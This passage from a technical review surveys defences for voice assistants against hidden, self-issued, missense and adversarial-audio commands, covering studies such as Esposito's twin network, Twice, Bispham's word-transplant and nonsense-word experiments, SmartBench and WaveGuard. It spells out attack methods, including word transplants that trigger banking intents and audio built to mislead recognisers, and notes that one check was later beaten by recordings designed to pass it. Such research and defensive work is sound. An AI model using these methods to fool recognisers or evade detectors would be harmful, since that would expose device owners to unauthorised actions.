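The sampling method matters as well as the sample size. If the provider drew a new 1 per cent sample for every request, each of the 50 copies would have a separate chance of about 9 per cent of triggering the alarm, and the probability that at least one did so would be about 99 per cent. An alarm would not stop the other copies unless the provider had yet to answer them, but the provider could store the fingerprint and block the recording from then on.

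Timing matters just as much. Suppose the attacker spreads the 500 copies at random over a day, and the provider compares only requests that arrive within ten seconds of each other. The shared pool still receives about five copies that day, but the probability that any two arrive within ten seconds of each other is only about 0.3 per cent. A provider could compare requests over a longer period, but it would have to store more fingerprints and make far more comparisons, each with a small risk of a false match.

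This kind of live check is good at detecting mass broadcasts, no matter how the command is disguised. If a television channel broadcasts a song with a hidden command, the devices that respond will all send recordings of the same song.

The check misses attacks on a single home and attacks that send each home a different recording. The malware attack that He and colleagues studied uses different recordings because each command is in the owner's own voice. A simpler attack could generate the command in many synthetic voices. The altered Burger King advertisements show that changing a recording doesn't require much skill, although nobody has published how much they differed from the original or how Google had blocked it.

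A provider could try to close this gap by comparing intents instead of sounds. If requests to unlock a door became 50 times as frequent at three in the morning, it could notice the increase even if every voice was different. But matching intents are much weaker evidence of an attack than matching recordings, because many people ask for the same thing at the same time. The provider would have to learn when requests normally peak, and it could still miss a small attack among genuine requests.

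### Commands that a device plays to itself

A speaker can also be both the source and the target of an attack. *Alexa versus Alexa* (Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella, 2022) showed that an Echo carries out commands in audio it is playing, so the attacker needs no other loudspeaker in the room. Esposito's doctoral thesis, *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands* (2023), describes two practical ways to deliver the audio, through a malicious radio station on the Alexa service or a Bluetooth connection to the speaker. Amazon acknowledged the vulnerabilities Esposito reported and partially fixed them.

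Comparing homes in real time might detect a command broadcast by a radio station with many listeners, but not one streamed over Bluetooth to a single speaker. In its guidance for advertisers, Amazon recommends leaving "Alexa" out of advertisements that play on Alexa devices because there is no reliable way to prevent a device from waking itself.

One proposed remedy is to search everything the speaker plays for the wake word. Esposito objects that small speakers may lack the computing power for this. If the search ran in the cloud instead, the provider would receive everything the owner played, including private audio sent by Bluetooth. Another proposal is to check the direction of the sound, since a wake word from the speaker itself should appear to come from several directions at once. The Echo devices Esposito tested were still vulnerable, and he could not tell whether such measures were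 missing or ineffective.

Esposito's own solution compares the audio a speaker is playing with the audio its microphone records in the same home. If someone speaks a command over a song, the microphone records both the song and the voice, so the two recordings differ. If the command is part of the song, they should be nearly the same. As in Amazon's live matching, similarity counts as evidence against the request.

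He first tried acoustic fingerprints and found them ineffective, probably because a fingerprint is designed to recognise a song despite other sounds in the room. That is useful against broadcasts, but it also means the fingerprint may still match when one of those sounds is the owner giving a command. Subtracting one waveform from the other doesn't work either, because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all alter the sound.

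He therefore used a twin neural network, which processes two inputs with the same network and measures how far apart the results are. The software turns each recording into a mel spectrogram, a picture of its energy over time and frequency with more detail at the frequencies people hear best. The network reduces each picture to a list of 20 numbers. If f(p) is the list for the played audio and f(r) the list for the recorded audio, the distance is

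D = ‖f(p) − f(r)‖

The check accepts the command as genuine if D is greater than 0.4. During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

L = (1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ max(0, 1 − D)²

Y is 0 when the speaker played the command, which leaves only the first term. That term shrinks as the two lists become more alike. Y is 1 when a person spoke the command, which leaves only the second term, and that term reaches zero once the distance is at least 1. The network thus learns to ignore the room's distortions but still respond to an added voice.

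No suitable data existed, so Esposito made 70 pairs of played and recorded audio, each about six seconds long. In 40, he spoke a command while the Echo played music, speech or white noise. The other 30 contained self-issued commands, ten each of synthetic speech, real speech and adversarial audio hidden in songs. He trained the network on half of the pairs, plus copies with altered speed, pitch or frequencies, and tested it on the other 35.

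On average over ten training runs, the network classified 97 per cent of the test pairs correctly, missing 0.6 of the 15 attacks and wrongly flagging 0.4 of the 20 genuine commands. These figures are probably optimistic, because Esposito took the best result from each run on the same 35 pairs and chose the threshold of 0.4 by comparing such results. All the genuine commands also came from one person, 60 centimetres from the device in a quiet room, with the Echo's volume at 5.

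He then took a network that had classified all 35 test pairs correctly and changed the conditions:

| Change | Self-issued commands caught | Genuine commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 20 of 20 |
| Background noise raised from 20 to 40 decibels | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Three new speakers | 3 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Volume lowered to 3 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Volume raised to 7 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
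| Device moved to another room | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| New room, new speakers, more noise, lower volume and greater distance | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The network still accepted most genuine commands, including nine of ten spoken by a synthetic voice through a separate loudspeaker, but its detection of attacks was much less stable. Changing the volume, as owners often do, reduced the detection rate from 100 to 40 per cent. The samples are small, so 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. But detection fell under every changed condition, so 97 per cent is not a reliable estimate of the rate in an ordinary home. More varied training data might improve it.

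Esposito also tested whether an anomaly detector could detect attacks without the played audio. He trained two standard methods only on recordings of genuine commands. On raw spectrograms, one flagged every test sample and the other flagged none. The second method performed nearly as well as his own solution only when it used the 20 numbers from his network, which had already learned from examples of attacks.

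The twin network was too large for the speakers it would protect. It needed up to 400 megabytes of working memory, while a third-generation Echo Dot had about 256. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer of roughly comparable speed, it took almost four seconds to check a command. On a cloud server it took between 0.25 and 0.61 seconds, so Esposito recommended running it there, alongside the speech recogniser. The speaker would then have to send both the command and the audio it was playing at the time.

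He did not test attacks designed to deceive the network, but he pointed out that someone could use the check to block the owner's commands. A hidden device near the speaker could pick up the owner's voice and immediately stream it back through the speaker. The played and recorded audio would then both contain the command, so the check would reject a genuine request as self-issued.

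## Can the wording of a command show that the user did not give it?

Comparing recordings doesn't help if an attacker plays a new recording in a single home. But the provider still has the transcript, and the request may be unusual for the device's owner. *Voice Presentation Attack Detection through Text-Converted Voice Command Analysis* (Kwak, Huh and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea in a check called Twice, which examines only the words of a command and the application that would carry it out.

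They wanted a check that does not depend on the voice. According to their paper, speaker recognition is 80 to 90 per cent accurate in background noise, so providers set lenient thresholds to avoid rejecting their own customers. He et al. described the same compromise in 2024. But an attacker who passes the voice test still has to request something useful. In one scenario from the Twice paper, an acquaintance has secretly recorded the victim's voice. When she leaves her locked phone on a table for a few minutes, he plays commands to it in her voice to steal her credit card details or transfer money.

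### How Twice scores a command

After the server transcribes a command and matches it to an application, Twice converts both results into numbers. It represents the transcript as a bag of words, a list of how often each word occurs, regardless of order. "Open Samsung Pay" gets a 1 for each of its three words and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. A second list has one position for each application, with a 1 for the matched application and 0s elsewhere. The server also records the time of each command, but Twice does not use it.

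The classifier is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each number. Carlini and colleagues had used the same method on audio features. Kwak and colleagues also tried a support vector machine and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, but chose logistic regression for its accuracy and speed. It took about 0.11 milliseconds per command. Speed matters because a provider may expect one graphics processor to handle 100 or more voice sessions at once.

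Twice trains two versions of the classifier on the same examples of attacks. The global model also learns from the genuine commands of 700 users, so it can protect a new customer immediately, while the per-user model learns from one person's genuine commands. Kwak and colleagues recommend switching to the per-user model after about 500 commands.

If the probability reaches a threshold, the assistant holds back its response and asks for a PIN. Users can choose how strict the threshold is. When someone enters the correct PIN, Twice records the command as genuine and uses it to update that person's model.

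Suppose Maya, an invented user, has a new phone and says "open Samsung Pay" in a shop. The table shows how each model might score the request, with invented weights:

| Feature | Global model | Maya's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| "open" | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| "Samsung" | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| "pay" | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Payment application | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Probability of attack | 0.88 | 0.05 |

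With a threshold of 0.5, the global model flags the request and the phone asks for her PIN. After 500 commands, 40 of which are this request, Twice switches to her own model and the phone stops asking.

Now suppose an attacker plays "change voice password". Maya has never said this, so the words appear only in the attack examples, and her model gives them high weights. If the sum is 4, the probability is 0.98 and the phone asks for a PIN that the attacker doesn't have. If the attacker plays "open Samsung Pay" instead, the probability is 0.05, the same as when Maya says it.

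### What the tests of Twice measured

A large technology company supplied the English commands that about 3 million US smartphone users gave its assistant in November and December 2017. Kwak and colleagues removed entries that had no text or that the assistant had not processed successfully, which left 34.6 million commands from 2.6 million users.

In November, 87.48 per cent of users gave the assistant fewer than 20 commands, and about half gave four or fewer. Only 661 users, or 0.04 per cent, gave 500 or more.

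The company had no records of attacks, so the experimenters built an attack set from the same logs. They started with 99 risks from a survey of smartphone users' concerns, such as someone reading their credit card details, changing their PIN or posting on their Facebook wall. For each risk, they chose keywords and synonyms and searched the logs for commands that contained them. For the Facebook risk, for instance, they searched for "Facebook" together with "post", "share", "upload" or a similar word. Removing duplicates and harmless matches left 262,887 sensitive commands. Since 69 per cent of these set alarms, the experimenters used at most 1,000 commands from each category.

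They trained the models on the first 26 days of November and tested them on the last four. The average equal error rate was about 3.4 per cent, provided that Twice used the global model for people with fewer than 500 commands and the per-user model for the rest. They then kept the thresholds from this test and applied them to 17,092 sensitive commands from December. The global model detected 95.7 per cent. The per-user models varied with the amount of history:

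| Commands given in the first 26 days of November | December attacks missed by the per-user model |
|---|---|
| 20–29 | 10.1% |
| 30–49 | 8.3% |
| 50–99 | 5.9% |
| 100–499 | 4.3% |
| 500–999 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 or more | 1.7% |

The detection rate of 95.7 per cent came with more false alarms than the equal error rate suggests. Kwak and colleagues expected Twice to flag about 10 per cent of a new user's genuine commands, and less than 5 per cent once it switched to the per-user model. The per-user models of occasional users also flagged more genuine commands as December went on, perhaps because these people were trying commands they had not used before.

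A separate test covered 29,979 people who had given at least 20 commands, at least one of them sensitive. About a quarter of these people gave sensitive commands more than 20 per cent of the time. Twice kept the average equal error rate below 5 per cent by choosing the better model for each group.

### Sensitive commands are not the same as attacks

Real users had given the assistant every command in the attack set, presumably for ordinary reasons, so the label "attack" identifies a sensitive subject rather than an intruder. In the main test, the experimenters also kept the same command from appearing in both the attack set and the genuine set, so "open Samsung Pay" could not count as an attack in one case and as genuine when an owner said it.

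So the 95.7 per cent mostly measures how well the global model recognises 99 kinds of sensitive command. A provider could achieve something similar by listing the sensitive actions and always asking for a PIN. Samsung's assistant, Bixby, already required people to unlock their phones for most useful commands. The advantage of Twice over a fixed list is that its per-user model can let people repeat their usual sensitive requests without interruption.

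The test on people who used sensitive commands is more realistic, because it allowed the same command to come from both the user and the attacker. But no threshold can separate two commands with the same transcript and application. Kwak and colleagues acknowledge that Twice can't detect a replayed recording of the owner. They expect serious attackers to alter such recordings, for example to send money to a different person, and suspect that the added words would often reveal the attack. They did not test this, and an attacker who only wants to unlock the door doesn't need to add any words.

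Most people would also wait a long time for a per-user model. Someone who gives four commands a month needs more than ten years to reach 500. The test groups included only people with at least 20 commands in the training period, which left out most of the company's customers. A household that gives a smart speaker 20 commands a day would reach 500 in 25 days. However, several people may share that speaker, and Twice assumes one user per device.

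The 2017 logs record how people used one phone assistant, and habits have probably changed since then. Regardless of such changes, a malicious command can be identical to one the user would give.

### What a confidence threshold can reject

*Twice* tests whether a request is unusual, but it relies on the assistant's interpretation of the words, which a missense attack can exploit. The usual safeguard is a confidence threshold. If the best-matching intent scores below it, the assistant says it didn't understand.

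Developers of Alexa skills, which are third-party applications, can add a built-in intent called FallbackIntent that receives requests fitting none of the skill's other intents. Amazon's *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests* (2018) introduced it for English. Viscuso (2019), in *The Built-In FallbackIntent, PhoneNumber Slot (Beta), and Ordinal Slot (Beta)*, announced support for more languages and called such requests "out-of-domain". Developers can add example sentences to reject, and a forum answer reposted as *Why are my sentences returning my intent* also describes a sensitivity setting that makes the fallback catch more requests. Amazon presented the feature as a way to give customers a helpful reply, not as a defence against attackers.

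In her thesis, Bispham tested how well FallbackIntent resists deception. She built a dummy banking skill, modelled on one from the American bank Capital One, that could report a balance, list transactions and pay a bill. Without FallbackIntent, the skill matched even the word "hedgehogs" to one of these actions, but with FallbackIntent it rejected the word.

Bispham then wrote sentences in two ways. Word substitution replaces a word in a real command with an unrelated one, as in "How much ice-cream do I have", which made the skill report the balance. Word transplant puts words from the command into a new sentence where they have a different meaning. "What is a three phase current balance protection relay" is about electrical equipment, but it contains "what is", "current" and "balance", and the skill again reported the balance.

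Her pilot experiment used a larger Alexa skill, with FallbackIntent switched on, and a similar program built with RASA, an open-source library for language understanding. Both could also reset a password and block a card. She typed the sentences, so speech recognition played no part. Each program correctly handled five new genuine requests and rejected five harmless irrelevant sentences such as "I'll be back". The word transplants were more successful:

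| Action | Sentence | Alexa skill | RASA program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the balance | "I kept my balance in the current" | Triggered | Triggered |
| List transactions | "The transactions were for show" | Triggered | Rejected |
| Pay a bill | "Bill of an anchor" | Triggered | Rejected |
| Reset a password | "We can't recall our product" | Rejected | Rejected |
| Block a card | "Your card is an ace" | Triggered | Triggered |

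Word substitution triggered the intended action in two of five cases on the Alexa skill and one of five on RASA. One of these, "tell me the correct balance", hardly counts as an attack, because most people would also take it as a question about a balance.

The RASA program may have rejected more sentences because Bispham had trained it with a large collection of irrelevant ones, but a test with five sentences per method is too small to establish a difference between the two systems. The results do show that a system can pass a test with harmless irrelevant input and still accept sentences written to deceive it.

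### Alexa's hidden jokes as a test

A dummy skill is trained on far fewer examples than a commercial assistant, so Bispham also tested Alexa itself on an Echo Dot. Because she had no real banking service to attack, she used 21 "Easter eggs", commands that developers hide in a product to amuse people. For example, Alexa responds to "open the pod bay door" with a line based on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

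Ten fluent English speakers received the commands and a list of dictionary definitions. They wrote sentences with different meanings that reused as many of the original words as possible and added few new ones. One speaker read all the sentences to the device from about two feet away. Bispham excluded any sentence in which Alexa misheard an important word, so the remaining results concern only how it understood the intent.

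Of the 147 remaining sentences, 15 triggered the intended Easter egg. "Open the door there's a pod in the bay" produced the film reply, and "it may force me to be with you" worked as "may the Force be with you". Of the 40 sentences that reused every important word and added none, 10 succeeded, compared with 5 of the other 107. Keeping the original word order or grammatical structure made no clear difference.

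Alexa therefore seems to have relied mainly on which words were present, much like the bag of words in Twice. Such a check might still flag a missense attack on a bank account, because the matched application would be the bank's. Kwak and colleagues did not test sentences like these.

Alexa rejected or misdirected about 90 per cent of the sentences, so its defences had some effect. But an attacker can try sentences on a speaker at home and then use only one that works. In an earlier trial, "buy a coin for a flip" added an item to the shopping basket of the linked Amazon account instead of making Alexa flip a coin.

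The experiment has several limits. An attacker would have to include the wake word and, for a bank's skill, the phrase that opens it. Bispham did not test whether listeners understood the sentences differently from the commands. For some similar pairs they might not have, such as "is low-fat cake a lie?" for "is the cake a lie?". The results date from 2020 or earlier, and Amazon regularly retrained the system.

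### Comparing the meaning in two languages

Word transplants depend on words with several meanings, and other languages often have a separate word for each meaning. German, for example, uses "Guthaben" for the balance of an account and "Gleichgewicht" for physical balance. Bispham suggested using these differences to detect missense attacks, building on work in which Navigli and Ponzetto used several languages to tell word meanings apart.

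The check would translate the transcript into a second language and pass it to a language-understanding system trained in that language. The assistant would carry out the command only if this system inferred the same intent as the original system. For example, Google Translate translated "I kept my balance in the current" as "Ich habe mein Gleichgewicht im Strom gehalten". This sentence shares no important words with the German version of "tell me the current balance", so a German system would be unlikely to report an account balance.

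Bispham had no assistant that worked this way, so she used word counts as a rough substitute. She translated nine successful word transplants and their target commands into German, and counted the important words each pair shared before and after translation. The number fell in seven of the nine pairs and stayed the same for "your card is an ace" and "is low-fat cake a lie?".

This makes the idea plausible, but the count leaves out sentences that Google Translate got wrong, and at least one of those would probably have defeated the check. Google Translate rendered "bill of an anchor", which refers to the pointed tip of an anchor, as "Rechnung eines Ankers". "Rechnung" means an invoice, so the translation kept the confusion that made the attack work.

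Bispham also didn't measure false alarms on genuine commands. She expected some when a genuine command was mistranslated, and suggested letting the user override the block by answering a simple question. The check would not catch an overt command such as "unlock the front door", because it has the same meaning in both languages.

### Using what is happening in the home

To judge whether an overt command is plausible, a check needs information about the home.

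At a minimum, the assistant can compare the requested action with the devices in the home. In *Trail* (2026), three small versions of the language model Qwen2.5 converted requests into device commands for a home with two light bulbs, a thermostat and a front-door lock. One version produced a command for a bedroom air conditioner that didn't exist. A list of valid devices would block that command, but it can't determine which bulb someone means by "the light". *Trail* argues that the model should work this out from the context or decline to act. For another request, all three versions produced invalid commands that could have left the front door unlocked. Checking the intent can therefore prevent the assistant's own mistakes as well as attacks.

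A more ambitious check learns what usually happens in the home. *Aegis* (2019) built a model of how devices behave during people's daily activities and flagged departures from it. It used a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. The simplest estimate of that probability is

P(next | current) = (times the next state followed the current one) / (times the current state occurred)

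Suppose the sensors in a home have recorded the state "everyone out, door locked" 500 times. In 490 cases the next event was a family member arriving with their phone, and in ten the thermostat switched on. No one has ever unlocked the door directly from this state, so the estimated probability is zero and the check flags a command to unlock it, whatever the voice or wording. It would also flag the command if it came from a returning owner whose phone battery had died.

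*Aegis* reported accuracy above 95 per cent in tests with real users and Samsung SmartThings devices. But a detector that monitors events as they happen would flag a door only after it had opened. To use such a model as a sanity check, an assistant could add the requested action to the recent record as if it had already happened, and carry out the action only if the model classed the result as normal.

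Later work also considered timing and rare behaviour. *Effective Anomaly Detection in Smart Home by Integrating Event Time Intervals* (2022) observed that an attack can delay some events without changing their order, so its detector also scored the intervals between events. The data came from ten days in one test home, too short a period to include seasonal changes or most rare events. *Make Your Home Safe* (2024) used an autoencoder to flag unusual sequences. It argued that earlier methods performed poorly because they handled infrequent behaviour, timing and random variation badly. Infrequent behaviour matters especially for voice commands because a household may transfer money or let in a plumber only a few times a year.

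Like Twice, these detectors need enough history, and that history becomes outdated. *Synthetic User Behavior Sequence Generation with Large Language Models for Smart Homes* (2025) noted that habits change with the seasons, working hours and lifestyle, and that existing detectors struggle with such changes. *Semantic-aware Graph-guided Behavior Sequences Generation with Large Language Models for Smart Homes* (2025) proposed generating new behavior sequences with a language model and retraining the detector on them. This could help a home with little data, though the generated routines may miss one family's peculiar habits.

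### Asking a language model whether the situation is normal

A large language model has already learned a great deal about how people live, so it might recognise an anomaly without any history from the home. Zou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SmartBench*, tested this with 4,400 samples, half of them normal. In one task the models saw the state of 62 devices at a single moment. In the other they saw a sequence of events with times and a short description of the household. The results for four of the tests show the trade-off:

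| Task | Model | Anomalies detected | Normal samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single moment | GPT-5 | 68.9% | 5.5% |
| Single moment | Gemini 3 Pro | 85.2% | 29.7% |
| Sequence of events | GPT-5 | 48.8% | 22.2% |
| Sequence of events | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 78.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on the sequences, at 67.6 per cent. Because half the samples were anomalies, a program that flagged every sequence would have scored 66.7 per cent. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the average across models to 71.2 per cent on a smaller set.

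These models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. GPT-5 generated some of the normal samples, which may have made those samples easier for it to recognise. The anomalies included malfunctions and wasted energy as well as security risks, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would judge a spoken command.

In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to that. They filmed 17 short scenes in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 of them, the assistant should not have acted on its own, for example because the speech came from the television or someone was talking to another person. The other three scenes required action because two contained genuine commands and one showed a person falling.

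A model that saw only the video and the proposed action took no wrong actions in the 14 scenes where it should not have acted, but it also failed to act in the three where it should have. When the researchers added a transcript of the speech, the model acted wrongly in four of the 14 scenes and still completed none of the three genuine actions. Zhang and colleagues attribute the extra errors to noisy transcripts. With only three genuine actions, a single clip changes their completion rate by 33 percentage points, so the pilot can't give a reliable error rate. A low number of unsafe actions is also not enough to show that a model works, because a program that always refused would have been right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82 per cent, without carrying out any commands.

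## Can a second analysis of the audio expose a false command?

A covert command can pass checks on wording and habits by producing an ordinary transcript. If someone plays meaningless syllables and the recogniser transcribes them as "turn on light", only the audio contains evidence of the attack. Some defences therefore analyse the audio a second time and compare the results.

### Commands made of nonsense words

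Bispham and colleagues made such commands for Google Assistant in 2018, inspired by the invented words teachers use when children learn to read. They started with the wake phrase "Hey Google" and short commands such as "what's my name", "turn on light" and "turn light red". A program changed the consonants at the start of each word to produce a rhyme and discarded any result that was a real English word. For example, "turn on light" became "purn hon klight", and "what's my name" became "smots kai spaim".

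The experimenters first gave the assistant synthesised recordings of these phrases as audio files. About 200 attempts produced 15 nonsense versions of the wake phrase that worked, and about 2,000 attempts produced 15 working commands. The experimenters then combined the two sets into 225 complete commands and played them aloud from a phone. Four succeeded. One turned on a light and three turned a light red, but even these did not work reliably when replayed.

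Twenty native English speakers then listened to 12 of the successful recordings. In her thesis, Bispham counts 19 of the sets of answers as valid. Three people recognised "turn on light" in one recording, but nobody recognised the wake phrase or any other command. Eight found no meaning in any of the nonsense, and others wrote down unrelated phrases such as "hands off the yacht".

A success rate below 1 per cent does little to stop an attacker who can search for working phrases at home. In a second experiment, Bispham made the search more efficient by replacing one word at a time, keeping the versions that worked and combining them into complete nonsense. Between 12 and 64 per cent of the resulting commands worked as audio files, depending on the target, although none worked for "turn light red". Only 4 of 40 commands worked when played aloud, and all four contained at least one real word.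 For two of the four, no listener understood the whole command.

### Why a second transcript may differ

A recogniser learns from many voices and recording conditions, so a small change to genuine speech should have little effect on the transcript. Adversarial audio is usually less stable, because the attacker tunes it to one recogniser and it often stops working if either the recogniser or the audio changes. A check can therefore change one of them, transcribe the command again, and flag it if the two transcripts differ too much.

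One way to measure the difference is the character error rate. It counts the characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one:

CER = edits / length of the longer transcript

*WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that hid "hey google" in a recording of someone saying "this is no place for you". The recogniser transcribed the altered recording as "hey google", but after the researchers reduced the audio quality, it transcribed the recording as "this is no place for you". Changing one transcript into the other takes 19 character edits, including spaces. Dividing by the 24 characters in the longer transcript gives a character error rate of 0.79.

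Suppose the same check receives the original recording, without the hidden command. The first transcript is "this is no place for you", and the reduced quality changes "place" to "plate" in the second. One edit in 24 characters gives a rate of 0.04. With a threshold of 0.4, the check flags the altered recording and accepts the genuine one.

The difference is so large because the hidden command has almost nothing in common with the spoken words. An attacker might instead alter a recording of "lock the front door" so that the recogniser transcribes it as "unlock the front door". If the second transcript contains the original words, the two transcripts differ by only two characters in 21, a rate of 0.10. A threshold low enough to flag this would also flag many genuine commands with small transcription errors. Comparing intents would work better here, because locking and unlocking a door are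 different actions.

### Using a second recogniser

Cheng, Sankar and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Command Detection Using Parallel Speech Recognition Systems*, proposed running a simpler recogniser alongside the main one. The assistant carries out a command only if the two transcripts are close enough. They measured the difference in whole words:

WER = (replaced words + added words + missing words) / words in the reference transcript

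If the main transcript is "unlock the front door" and the second is "lock the front door please", one word is different and one is extra, so the word error rate is 2/4, or 50 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per cent if the second transcript is much longer than the first.

For the main recogniser, the researchers used a neural network from Kaldi, an open-source speech recognition toolkit. They paired it with each of four other recognisers. They tested the pairs with 20 commands hidden in music, computed to deceive the Kaldi network, and 20 genuine commands spoken by a synthetic voice. The table gives each recogniser's word error rate, measured against the correct text for genuine commands and the attacker's intended text for hidden ones. The AUC measures how well each pair separated genuine commands from hidden ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

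| Second recogniser | Errors on genuine commands | Errors on hidden commands | AUC of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocketsphinx, designed for small devices | 63.0% | 139.7% | 0.898 |
| A different Kaldi neural network | 73.3% | 98.6% | 0.833 |
| An older type of Kaldi model | 44.5% | 97.3% | 0.889 |
| The same older model with half the training data | 47.9% | 100.0% | 0.773 |

The main recogniser had an error rate of only 12.3 per cent on the hidden commands and transcribed seven of them perfectly, while none of the four alternatives produced a useful transcript. Even so, the best pair detected only half of the attacks at a threshold that flagged no genuine commands, because the two recognisers also disagreed about genuine speech. The main one had an error rate of 39.7 per cent on the genuine commands, so a low threshold would have rejected many of them. More accurate recognisers would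 probably agree more often and allow a lower threshold.

The test produced no false alarms, but with only 20 genuine commands, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The researchers also gave the recordings directly to the software instead of playing them in a room, and they used no human voices for the genuine commands.

Cheng and colleagues wanted the second recogniser to be quick enough to retrain often, so that an attacker could not easily obtain the current version. Halving the training data for the older Kaldi model shortened its training by 22 per cent. It also reduced the AUC from 0.889 to 0.773, a considerable loss, although they described the protection as comparable.

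They also describe an earlier detector by Zeng and colleagues that compared the outputs of several recognisers, including commercial ones from Google and Amazon. It was highly accurate, but less so when the hidden command resembled the words people heard. This is the same difficulty as with "lock" and "unlock".

A second recogniser might also detect some nonsense commands. Bispham retested hers six months later, after Google had changed the assistant. Eight of the 15 successful commands and eight of the 15 wake phrases no longer worked. If two versions of one assistant respond differently to about half of these sounds, two separately trained recognisers may too. Retraining the main recogniser is not enough by itself, because 40 nonsense commands that had previously failed now worked.

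### Transcribing an altered copy of the audio

Hussain and colleagues avoided the need for a second recogniser by changing the audio instead. WaveGuard transcribes the original recording, applies a transformation and gives the result to the same recogniser. If C(x) is the transcript of the recording x, and g(x) is the transformed recording, it flags the command when

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

where t is the threshold. The transformation has to be strong enough to disrupt an attack but mild enough to preserve genuine speech. The researchers tried five:

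| Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | Reduces 16,000 measurements of the sound per second to 6,000, then estimates the missing ones |
| Coarser measurements | Rounds each measurement to one of 64 levels |
| Filtering | Weakens the lowest and highest frequencies |
| Mel spectrogram | Reduces the sound to its energy in 80 frequency bands, then rebuilds the audio |
| Linear predictive coding | Describes the sound with a simple model of the human vocal tract, then rebuilds it |

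The last two discard information that matters little for understanding speech. Rebuilding audio from a mel spectrogram, for example, requires software to estimate the phase, which is the timing of the waves at each frequency. This estimate differs from the original, so it may destroy an attack that depends on the exact waveform. Linear predictive coding estimates each measurement from those before it:

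x(n) = a₁x(n−1) + a₂x(n−2) + … + a₂₀x(n−20) + e(n)

The 20 coefficients represent the shape of the vocal tract, and e(n) is the part of the signal they do not predict, which corresponds to the vocal cords or the breath. WaveGuard keeps the coefficients but replaces e(n) with random noise. The words should remain recognizable because the coefficients contain most of the information about them.

For the tests, Hussain and colleagues used 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech. They altered them with four attacks on two recognisers, Mozilla's DeepSpeech and Google's Lingvo. Three of the attacks aimed at a chosen phrase, such as "browse to evil dot com". The fourth, called a universal attack, added the same disturbance to every recording and only tried to make the transcript wrong. The researchers chose the threshold on separate recordings and then measured accuracy,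 the share of altered and genuine recordings that WaveGuard classified correctly:

| Transformation | Accuracy on attacks with a chosen phrase | Accuracy on the universal attack | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 88% | 0.148 s |
| Coarser measurements | 95–99% | 88% | 0.001 s |
| Filtering | 99.5–100% | 86% | 0.035 s |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 92% | 0.569 s |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 83% | 0.781 s |

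Where its accuracy was 100 per cent, WaveGuard detected every attack and flagged no genuine recordings. The paper does not give false-positive rates for the other results. Finding no false positives in 100 genuine recordings is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3 per cent, so this is much stronger evidence than Cheng and colleagues had. The lower scores for the universal attack matter less for voice assistants, because an attacker who wants to unlock a door needs to produce a particular transcript.

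One of the attacks was designed using simulated room acoustics so that it would still work when played aloud. Its hidden commands changed less under most transformations than those of a similar attack without this feature, but WaveGuard still classified between 95 and 100 per cent of the recordings correctly. These results don't show how well WaveGuard detects attacks designed to evade it, because the attacks in this test did not take it into account.

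The check requires two transcriptions. If the provider runs them at the same time, only the transformation adds delay. The transformation took less than a second on an ordinary processor, while DeepSpeech needed 2.54 seconds to transcribe an average recording on the same processor.

Bispham expected such transformations to be much less effective against attacks that people design by hand and play aloud. Her nonsense words are audible speech sounds, so a transformation that preserves speech should preserve them too. But full commands made of these words often failed when she replayed them, so their transcripts are not entirely stable. WaveGuard's tests did not include nonsense commands.

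### Comparing part of the recording with the whole

A check can also leave the sound unchanged, transcribe only the beginning, and compare the result with the same part of the full transcription. Yang and colleagues proposed this in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), because a recogniser should transcribe the first half of genuine speech in much the same way whether or not it receives the second half. An attacker who computes an alteration for the complete recording may not preserve this consistency.

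The check transcribes the complete recording, then transcribes a fixed portion from the beginning. It compares the second transcript with the corresponding part of the first and flags the command if the word error rate is too high. If a person says "unlock the front door", the first half should produce "unlock the" both times, giving an error rate of zero. If an attacker has altered a recording of "what is the weather" so that the whole produces "unlock the front door", the first half alone might produce "what is". Both words differ from "unlock the", so the error rate would be 100 per cent.

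On DeepSpeech, this method reached an AUC of 0.936 with recordings from Common Voice and 0.930 with LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, by Akinwande and colleagues, reports both figures in its comparison but gives no false-positive rate for them.

Akinwande and colleagues raised two objections. First, someone has to decide where to cut the recording, and a poor choice can make the recogniser mishear genuine speech. A cut in the middle of "front", for instance, could leave a fragment that the recogniser turns into another word. Second, an attack may need to change only one word. If "Alexa, please call the doctor" becomes "Alexa, please call the doorman", most of the words stay the same, so the error rate may be low. The attack could also leave the beginning unchanged, in which case comparing the beginnings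 would find nothing. Attackers later defeated this check by designing recordings to pass it.

### Looking for unusual activity inside the recogniser

Akinwande and colleagues proposed searching for unusual activations, the numbers that a network's units produce while it processes audio. Their method compares a recording's activations with those from several hundred ordinary recordings, so it needs no second transcript.

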